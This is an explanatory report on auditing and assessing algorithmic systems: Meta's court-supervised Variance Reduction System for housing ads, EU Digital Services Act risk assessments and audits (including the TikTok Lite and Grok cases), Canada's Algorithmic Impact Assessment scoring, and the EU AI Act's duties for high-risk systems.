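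Outsiders couldn't inspect the delivery software, so they tested it by buying ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues as the first to run pairs of ads in a way that separated the platform's choices from the advertiser's. Ali's team found that the ads' audiences were skewed by sex and race.

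The legal case moved slowly:

- August 2018: an official at the US housing department (HUD) filed a complaint about both targeting and delivery.
- March 2019: Facebook settled a separate lawsuit by civil rights groups and agreed to limit the targeting of housing, job and credit ads. HUD formally charged the company the same month.
- June 2022: the Justice Department sued Meta and settled on the same day.
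- January 2023: the two sides agreed on numeric targets, and the new system began operating.

The settlement came more than five and a half years after ProPublica's first report, and the system started more than six years after that report. Negotiation took up much of that time. The law gave the government 30 days from April 2019 to sue, but the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that both sides agreed to suspend the deadline while they negotiated.

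Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum (Reuters, 2022). It also stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing ads. The tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and outside researchers had found demographic bias in it even after the 2019 settlement.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's new Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. It applies to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing, and Meta separately looks for undeclared housing ads.

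1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads count for more. Meta works from a sample of about 6,000 people.
2. It sorts them into groups. Sex comes from users' profiles. Meta keeps no record of race, so it estimates race from surname and postal area, and assigns someone to a group when the estimated probability passes 50%. It adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can identify individuals.
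3. It counts the ad's impressions, meaning each time the ad appears on someone's screen, and works out each group's share.
4. It raises or lowers the ad's bids to bring those shares closer to the eligible audience.
5. It measures again while the ad is running and adjusts further.

The gap between the two sets of shares is called the variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

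In this invented example, the differences add up to 20 percentage points, so the variance is 10%.

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of impressions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| White | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

A variance of 10% means Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from one group to another to match the eligible audience. The settlement's looser threshold is also 10%, so this ad would pass. Yet Black users received 40% fewer impressions than their share of the audience, while White users received 20% more. The impact ratio is 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.50, so an ad can meet the threshold even when a small group is at a large disadvantage.

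The bids matter because Facebook holds an auction whenever it has a chance to show someone an ad. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Suppose a housing ad bids 10 to reach a particular woman, who has a 1% chance of responding, and has a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.12, and it loses to a rival ad worth 0.15. If women are seeing too little of the ad, the VRS might multiply the bid by 1.5. The ad's value then rises to 0.17 and it wins, though the advertiser doesn't see any of this process. The software that chooses the multiplier doesn't receive the woman's sex or race. It uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer to predict which adjustment would help.

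### The targets and the reviewer

The targets required Meta to keep the variance to no more than 10% or 5% for a minimum percentage of housing ads, called coverage, rather than for every ad. The next table gives the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. They come from the first and fifth reports by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed the system, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024).

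| Variance | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 impressions, and Guidehouse verified compliance in the three reports in between. But about one in seven larger ads still had a racial variance above 10% in mid-2024.

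Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, so this is a commissioned audit. But the Justice Department had to approve the firm, and could have asked the court to choose one if the two sides had disagreed. The reviewer also couldn't be a firm that either side had already hired for the case. These are stronger safeguards than New York's, where the employer or vendor picks the auditor alone.

The settlement let Guidehouse request any information necessary to verify compliance and take a dispute over access to court, but in practice Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It recalculated the variance from those totals, and its results matched Meta's exactly. The match rules out an arithmetic error but doesn't show that the totals were right.

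Guidehouse repeated the arithmetic and also invented a set of users and ads, had Meta process them 30 times, and compared the results with its own. Meta's privacy noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%, which made Meta look worse on average. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the 30 runs, so a single ad's figure is unreliable, even if the average over many ads is informative.

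The court could act against Meta, but only slowly. After one failed period, Meta only had to explain the cause and its plan to fix it. After two failed periods in a row, the parties could begin a formal dispute. The Justice Department then had to give Meta at least 60 days before asking the judge for "any remedy authorized by law or equity". Guidehouse's reports came out about two months after each period ended, so a fault could have lasted roughly a year before the judge heard of it. Meta passed every published review, so nobody has tested whether the sanction works.

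### Independent tests

Guidehouse measured ads only with the VRS running, so its reports can't show how much difference the system made. Imana and colleagues tested this from outside by running the same ads with and without the VRS, which they switched on by declaring an ad to be about housing. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, because Meta might have rejected real housing ads that they left undeclared.

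The study used 36 pairs, 18 to measure variance by sex and 18 by race, with audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records. Without Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race pairs. With the VRS, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was usually small even without the system.

This is good evidence that the VRS changes delivery, although the baseline was an estimate. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average of the ads with the VRS on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But with the VRS on, ads as different as golf and hair products also reached similar audiences, which the choice of baseline can't explain.

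With the VRS on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad in four of six comparisons. Researchers call this levelling down, which means a system becomes more equal by giving the better-off group less without helping the other. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS. The loss of reach therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from making delivery fairer.

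Meta had also voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, without the settlement's targets. Black users made up 60–65% of the hair product ad's audience with no VRS, 55–60% when the researchers declared it a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they declared it a housing ad. They tested only one ad this way, three times for each category, so the result needs repeating. Still, it suggests that the binding targets mattered, because Meta says it uses the same framework for all three kinds of ad.

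Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the targets. An ad that one hundred men see once each, and one woman sees a hundred times, has a variance of zero. And an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets by adjusting only small ads. To see how much this could matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. There is no evidence that Meta has exploited this gap.

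In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers based on the same research, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the VRS ignores disability, national origin and combinations of characteristics. The government's lawsuit had covered seven characteristics. An ad could reach the right proportions of women and of Black people but still reach few Black women, the group that the facial-analysis products served worst.

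The settlement measured ad delivery, the part of the process that Meta controls. That is a reasonable limit on Meta's responsibility, but it leaves unknown whether more people found homes. An ad targeted at a mostly White town can have a variance of zero and still reach mostly White people, because the eligible audience is mostly White too. A landlord can also turn away an applicant who saw the ad.

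Meta's defence is that the field had no agreed answer on fairness in personalised advertising, and it wrote when announcing the VRS that "we can't wait for a consensus". Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) calls the system cutting-edge. After the first review, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) described the reviewer's report as another important step towards fairness. Meta met the targets, which it had helped to set.

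### When the market moves

An ad's audience depends partly on what other advertisers are willing to pay, so delivery can become less fair without any change to Meta's software. Liu calls this kind of shift fairness drift and studied it in property taxes in Cook County, Illinois. The county revalues each area's homes every three years, and the values stay fixed in between.

In the county's southern suburbs, officials had overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. This removed nearly a fifth of the disparity before officials revalued any homes. In 2023, prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, and a new, more sophisticated model overvalued homes there. An audit of the model alone could have credited or blamed it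 for the effects of these price changes.

Liu didn't study advertising, but the auction example shows how the same thing could happen on Facebook. Suppose shops compete harder for women's attention before Christmas, and the rival ad's value rises from 0.15 to 0.20. The housing ad, with its bid multiplied by 1.5, is still worth 0.17 and now loses. The VRS would have to multiply the bid by more than 1.8 for the housing ad to win.

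The VRS handles this better than a one-off correction would, because it keeps measuring while an ad runs. But in the tests it took a few hours to have an effect, so a short campaign might end before then. The software also learned from past auctions, which may not be a reliable basis for predicting auctions in an unusual month.

A review every four months could miss such a month. If 90% of ads met the threshold in three months and only 60% in the fourth, with equal numbers of ads each month, coverage for the period would be 82.5%, above the 81% target. Liu argues that audits should be timed by changes in the market instead of by the calendar. For Meta, that could mean an extra review whenever the cost of reaching one group rises much faster than the cost of reaching another.

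### The end of court oversight

When the targets were agreed, the Department of Justice said oversight would last until 27 June 2026. There seems to have been no public announcement of an extension, a final assessment or a formal end, so the settlement probably expired on schedule.

The public record stops well before that date. The Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reviews, the last covering the period to August 2024. Under the agreed timetable, Guidehouse should have completed about five more. The settlement required Guidehouse to send its findings to Meta and the government but did not require it to publish them, so the later reports may exist without being public.

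The government's priorities had also changed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review cases based on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others. *Discrimination cases unravel as Trump scraps core civil rights tenet* (Mark and Meckler, 2025) reports that the Justice Department then ended several settlements early, including some with banks. Meta's settlement doesn't appear to have been among them. As of November 2025, the copy of the court record in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) showed no request to end it.

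If the settlement has expired, Meta must still obey the Fair Housing Act, but it no longer has to run the VRS, meet the targets or pay a reviewer. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, reports that Meta's help page still listed housing as a special ad category in August 2026. That listing doesn't show how Meta now delivers housing ads, but outsiders could find out by repeating the paired test. Imana and colleagues budgeted $20 for each ad, so their 36 main pairs would have cost at most $1,440.

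## The EU's duty to assess risks before launching platform features

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the largest online platforms and search engines duties that, unlike those in Meta's settlement, have no end date. Under one of these duties, a company planning to launch a feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks of its service must first assess those risks and send a report to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

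These duties cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designated the first 19 in April 2023, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. Its list of designated services shows that it added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026.

### A self-assessment and a paid audit

Under Article 34, each company has to assess its own service every year, as well as before launching a critical feature. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, set out the four kinds of risk it must look for:

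- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and personal well-being.

The company must consider how its recommendation software, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and handling of data affect these risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable and effective measures against them. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request, according to the text of the Act quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

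Article 37 adds a yearly commissioned audit, carried out by an independent firm that the company chooses and pays. The auditor is entitled to all relevant data, so it has far more than black-box access. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must have "a reasonable level of assurance" when it judges compliance. For each duty, it gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative, and it recommends changes unless the opinion is positive. The company must respond in writing, but the auditor can't force it to change anything. The Commission can, and it may fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

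The auditor doesn't examine a new feature before launch. It checks afterwards whether the company did so.

### When the public sees the results

The table shows the first cycle, with dates from the law firm Reed Smith's *D(SA)-Day for VLOPs and VLOSEs*, Holistic AI's *The conclusion of the first independent DSA audit period* and Compact's *From regulation to reality*.

| Date | Event | Who could read the results |
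| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 April 2023 | Commission designates 19 services | – |
| Late August 2023 | First risk assessments due | Company and Commission |
| August 2023 to August 2024 | Period covered by the first audits | Company and auditor |
| 28 November 2024 | Deadline for publishing the audits | Everyone |

The public therefore waited about 15 months to read which risks a company had identified in August 2023. A harmful feature launched that September could have been in use for more than a year by then. OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT should be due around the end of December 2026. If publication takes as long as it did in the first cycle, the public would read it in about April 2028, though OpenAI could publish it sooner.

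The Commission doesn't have to wait for publication, so the value of an early assessment depends largely on what the Commission does with it.

### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that the rewards would encourage addictive use. It was particularly concerned about children because it doubted that TikTok checked ages effectively.

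On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment for the app (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok missed that deadline and an extended one. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme two days later.

On 5 August 2024, 105 days after proceedings began, the Commission made TikTok's promises legally binding. TikTok must permanently withdraw the TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU and must not launch another that would get around the withdrawal. This was the first case closed under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

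TikTok stopped the rewards programme within a week of the Commission's demand, whereas Meta took years to change how it delivered housing ads. The Commission could move quickly because it only had to ask for a document that TikTok should already have sent, not show that the rewards had made anyone addicted. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, threatened to suspend the programme unless TikTok supplied "compelling proof of its safety", which put the burden of proof on the company.

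The duty still failed in its purpose, because people in two countries were using the programme before the Commission had seen any assessment of it. The Act requires a report before launch but does not make the company wait for approval. The case also ended without a fine or a ruling on whether the programme was addictive.

TikTok Lite was also a fairly easy case, because anyone could see the new app and TikTok could drop the rewards without touching its main product. A change to recommendation software is much harder to notice from outside, and companies largely decide for themselves which changes are critical. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that at least three of the first audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal rules on when to assess risks before launch, but none of the three identified a particular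 feature that should have been assessed. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so a company in its position might well have decided that no report was necessary.

### The Grok inquiry

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to make children appear undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

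On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an inquiry that partly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission a report on them before deployment (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission did not say that X had failed to send one.

The Commission's inquiry into Grok was still open on 3 December 2026, after 311 days, nearly three times as long as the whole TikTok Lite case. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November, shows no preliminary findings on Grok. At that formal step, the Commission sets out its case and lets the company reply.

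Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X acknowledged in its 2026 assessment that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere.

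Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that the chatbot is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. This seems right for the Grok functions people use inside X. But if a company can decide which of its products belong in the assessment, it can leave out the riskiest one, much as a New York employer can decide that its hiring software isn't covered.

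Establishing whether X sent a report before deployment should be simple, but showing which version of Grok required one may be harder because the chatbot gained its functions over time. Vergnolle and Albert also describe pressure from the United States government against enforcing the Act. The TikTok Lite proceedings may have moved faster mainly because TikTok gave in, so the Commission did not have to prove its case.

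A separate ban under the EU AI Act on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the existing ones.

### What the audits concluded

The auditing firm KPMG compared the opinions in the first two rounds of audits in KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026).

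| Opinion | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The shares add up to 100% in each round, so they seem to exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion. The companies also had many other exemptions. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* reports an average of 109 out-of-scope obligations per service in the first year, a number Deloitte expected to fall.

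Services passed their audits on most individual duties, but nearly every service failed at least one. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that Wikipedia was the only service to avoid a negative conclusion in the first round. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that had published their audits received negative opinions. The exceptions were Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat. Content moderation duties drew the most negative opinions that year, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

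KPMG describes the fall in negative opinions as improvement by the companies. That could be right, but KPMG audits some of them, and the fall could also reflect changes in the mix of services and auditors between the rounds.

Albert read all 19 first-round audits for their opinions on risk assessment and mitigation, the duties most relevant to foreseeing harm. Most were positive or positive with comments. Auditors gave no opinion on the main duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and only X received a negative opinion. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had matched each risk to a measure against it. A company could pass this check with a well-documented assessment that missed the main danger.

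### What auditors declined to judge

The four services without an opinion were all under investigation by the Commission. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large auditing firms, had advised its members to give no conclusion, in many cases, on a duty the Commission was already investigating. EY, Facebook's auditor, left out 14 provisions on these grounds, explaining that the Commission might hold important evidence EY hadn't seen.

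Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, rejects this reasoning. The Act contains no such exception, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the problem. Albert suspects that the audit firms fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That worry is understandable, but it leaves the public without an independent opinion on the duties most in doubt. An auditor could report its findings and say that other evidence might change the conclusion.

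Auditors also avoided judging algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording elsewhere. Yet Article 34 specifically requires companies to assess recommendation software, and auditors have a legal right to the data they would need to examine it.

Another gap is that auditors may rely on a company's own reading of the law. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's definitions where the Act is vague. For instance, Meta defined "timely" handling of some complaints as 72 hours. Holznagel objects that the auditor then checks whether a company meets its own standard instead of the law's. The Act also requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's setting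 for this did not stay switched on, but EY did not mention the problem.

Deloitte, itself an auditor, agrees that companies' differing interpretations led to very different benchmarks. The Commission's audit rules, reproduced by Lexaris, describe the audits as only one source of information among several.

### How auditors tested the software

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok tested three duties concerning algorithms. One duty bars platforms from profiling users to target ads when reasonably certain that those users are minors. YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that the service distinguished minors from adults, but published no method or error rate. Meta's auditors accepted the ages users had entered.

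KPMG was more candid in its audit of TikTok, saying it could not get enough evidence to tell whether users' choices had properly altered their recommendations throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube got positive ones based on unsupported claims. If this pattern is general, companies have a reason to avoid candid auditors. But EY carried out the other three audits, so the pattern may only reflect a difference between the two firms, and the confidential versions of the audits may contain evidence that the public ones lack.

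The auditors' methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers and watch a procedure at one moment. Recommendation software keeps changing as it learns from new data, so a single check is weak evidence of how it will behave for the rest of the year. A company's explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

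One proposal is for auditors to create simulated users, have them behave like teenagers or change their settings, and record what the platform shows them. Such a test would probably have revealed a setting that switches itself off.

Sekwenz and colleagues recommend checking random samples of posts from before moderation, to see what people try to upload, and from after it, to see what moderators miss. Random samples are better at catching common problems than rare ones, just as tests of ChatGPT can miss rare failures.

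### What happens after a bad audit

FTI Consulting, which does not follow the coalition's advice, judged X's risk assessment in the first round even though the Commission was investigating it. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation software, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X also claimed to have assessed data risks separately but couldn't produce that assessment.

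X declined to carry out the recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to the coalition and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and nothing in the Act prevented X from replacing the one auditor that had criticised its risk assessment. Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and some EU laws require it to protect independence.

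FTI also audits Pornhub, and in 2026 it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites.

Clearer standards may help more than another critical opinion. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their practices with those guidelines in the 2026 reports. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. These reports show what companies now consider, but not whether children are safer.

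The Commission has also begun to challenge the content of assessments. In November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had inadequately assessed how its main feed can lead users into long runs of videos about sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A month later, it made a similar preliminary finding about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments. The Commission had opened that case in April 2024, and Meta can still contest the finding.

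## Assessment duties across a system's life: Canada's directive and the EU AI Act

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the EU AI Act require an assessment of each system, before launch and again while it is in use, whereas the Digital Services Act requires a platform to assess its whole service. The Canadian directive covers only the federal government, but departments have had to follow it since April 2020, so there are years of records. The AI Act also covers companies and requires much more, but most of its duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or later.

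### Canada's questionnaire

The directive applies to software that makes or helps make administrative decisions, which are those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing benefit applications and filtering job applicants. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, but it is an internal policy of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, rather than a statute.

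A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Staff answer it when they start designing the system and again before launch, in case the system they built differs from the one they planned. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring:

1. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data and about the effects on people account for 107 of them.
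2. The safeguard questions are worth up to 77 points. They cover matters such as data quality, privacy, appeals and consultation.
3. If the safeguards score at least 80% of their maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise the risk score stays as it is.
4. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives an impact level from I to IV.

The level determines which safeguards the department must have. The table shows the main ones in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Amendments in June 2025 were meant to strengthen testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials.

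| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
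| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

Departments must publish the assessment at every level. At Level II and above, they must also publish the peer review or a summary of it before launch, and tell people that software is involved in the decision. At Levels III and IV, they must also publish a plain-language description of the system.

The directive also reserves the government's right to test a vendor's software and to let outsiders audit it. New York employers and their auditors usually lack that access.

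The scoring has odd effects near the boundaries between levels. Suppose a system scores 95 points for risk, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. If its safeguards score 62, the deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it in Level II. The software may then make the final decision alone, and the head of the department no longer has to approve the system. The department could earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points available for safeguards.

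A more serious flaw is the instruction that staff who don't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, that is the least risky answer. If staff follow the instruction literally, a department that never checked for a danger can get a lower impact level than one that checked and found it.

Peer reviewers can be officials from other public bodies, academics, researchers from non-profit groups or paid consultants. According to the Government of Canada's 2025 guidance on peer review, the department chooses its own reviewers, so a review by a consultant is a commissioned audit. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups where possible but doesn't require it.

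### One assessment, scored

An assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model for employment insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. Officers had a backlog of claims that might need recalculating. The model picks out the cases likely to matter most to claimants or to the programme, for officers to handle first.

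The model scored 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards. On the current scale, the safeguard score is about 38% of the maximum of 77, below the 80% needed for a deduction, so the final score stayed at 30. That is about 18% of the maximum of 169, which is Level I. These percentages are approximate because the department probably used an earlier version of the form, which had 51 risk questions and 34 safeguard questions, but the published result was also Level I.

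The model therefore needed no peer review, notice to claimants or special approval. This is defensible if officers still decide every case they open, but the model affects which cases they open first, and a claimant it wrongly ranks low could wait longer for money. The hospital software also only ranked people, and the harm came from its ranking. A reviewer might have asked whether some groups of claimants wait longer than others, but Level I did not require anyone outside the department to check this.

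An advantage of the Canadian system is that anyone can make this criticism, because a published assessment shows what a model is for and how its department scored the risk.

### How many systems have an assessment?

Departments are known to use far more AI systems than they have published assessments for. In November 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced a public register of these systems in *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems from 42 organisations in the register in *Bureaucratic Silences*. Before the register existed, Joanna Redden of Western University had compiled her own database of hundreds of federal uses, Global News reported.

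The government couldn't compile the register from its assessments alone. It also drew on freedom-of-information requests, answers to questions in Parliament and lists of the personal data that departments hold, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The shortfall is not a count of violations, because the directive exempts many systems:

- systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020, unless it has significantly modified them since;
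- the tax agency, the armed forces and parliamentary watchdogs such as the Auditor General;
- national security systems, though the government encourages departments to follow the rules where they can;
- uses that don't affect anyone's rights, such as spam filters and drafting tools;
- research and tests that don't affect real clients.

Canada's directive covers pilots on real clients, so a Canadian version of Amsterdam's welfare trial would have needed a published assessment before it began.

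Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use. Some of these may still fall under the directive, because a tool that only employees use can affect the public. For example, officers use the employment insurance model, but its results affect claimants. The directive also covers decisions about federal employees, as well as ordinary rule-based software that an AI register would leave out. The register and the set of systems that need an assessment therefore overlap only partly.

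No published study seems to match each system to its assessment, so nobody outside the government can calculate a compliance rate, just as nobody could in New York. A column in the register for each system's impact level, or the reason it has none, would largely solve this problem, but the fields Das and colleagues describe don't include one. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the government promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026, with more about training data, bias and quality checks.

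Evidence on timing is also thin. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, prepared for consultations in 2022, listed the timing of publication, periodic review and peer review among the directive's problems. The 2023 version clearly requires publication before launch, but it is hard to say how often departments meet that deadline.

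Departments must update an assessment when a system's functions or scope change, and otherwise on a schedule they choose. Retraining a model doesn't count as a significant modification if the model's analytical capabilities and functioning stay largely the same. This rule is sensible for routine maintenance, but the bias in Amsterdam's model reversed after retraining, and a department could miss a similar change if it wrongly judged that a retrained model was largely the same.

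Das and colleagues studied the quality of the register, not of the assessments. They found that the register describes what the software can do but leaves out how staff use their judgement, what training they get and how they handle uncertain results. In their view, this presents AI as a reliable tool instead of a decision that people can challenge. The assessment form includes questions about appeals and explanations, so it may be better on this point.

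The form has changed several times. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the team in charge calls it a work in progress. Such changes are reasonable for a new method, but they make scores from different years hard to compare.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act splits duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, welfare, credit scoring, policing or migration.

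The duties follow a system roughly in this order:

1. Risk management. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It reduces them, tests the system against measures it set in advance, and repeats the process for as long as the system is in use.
2. Documentation. The provider records the system's purpose, design, data, testing and limits, much as medical-device makers do, and keeps the file for ten years. Regulators can demand it, but the public can't.
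3. Conformity assessment. Before sale or first use, someone checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most systems on the Annex III list, that is the provider.
4. Fundamental-rights assessment. Before first use, some deployers describe how they will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm it could do and what they will do if harm occurs. They send the results to a regulator.
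5. Post-market monitoring. The provider keeps this up throughout the system's life and feeds the findings back into risk management.
6. Incident reports. The provider tells the regulator about serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten if someone has died.

Under the EU AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for hiring, welfare and the other Annex III uses apart from biometrics. According to the text of Article 43 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products. In Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that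 its design process and monitoring plans match the file.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, get more outside scrutiny. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, which are technical norms that the EU recognises as meeting the law. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, which is an outside assessor. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for that product, which may also involve a notified body.

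A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

Of the Act's requirements, the fundamental-rights assessment is the most likely to have revealed the fault in the hospital software, because the hospital had the evidence needed to find it. But the duty covers only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer using a hiring tool doesn't have to do the assessment.

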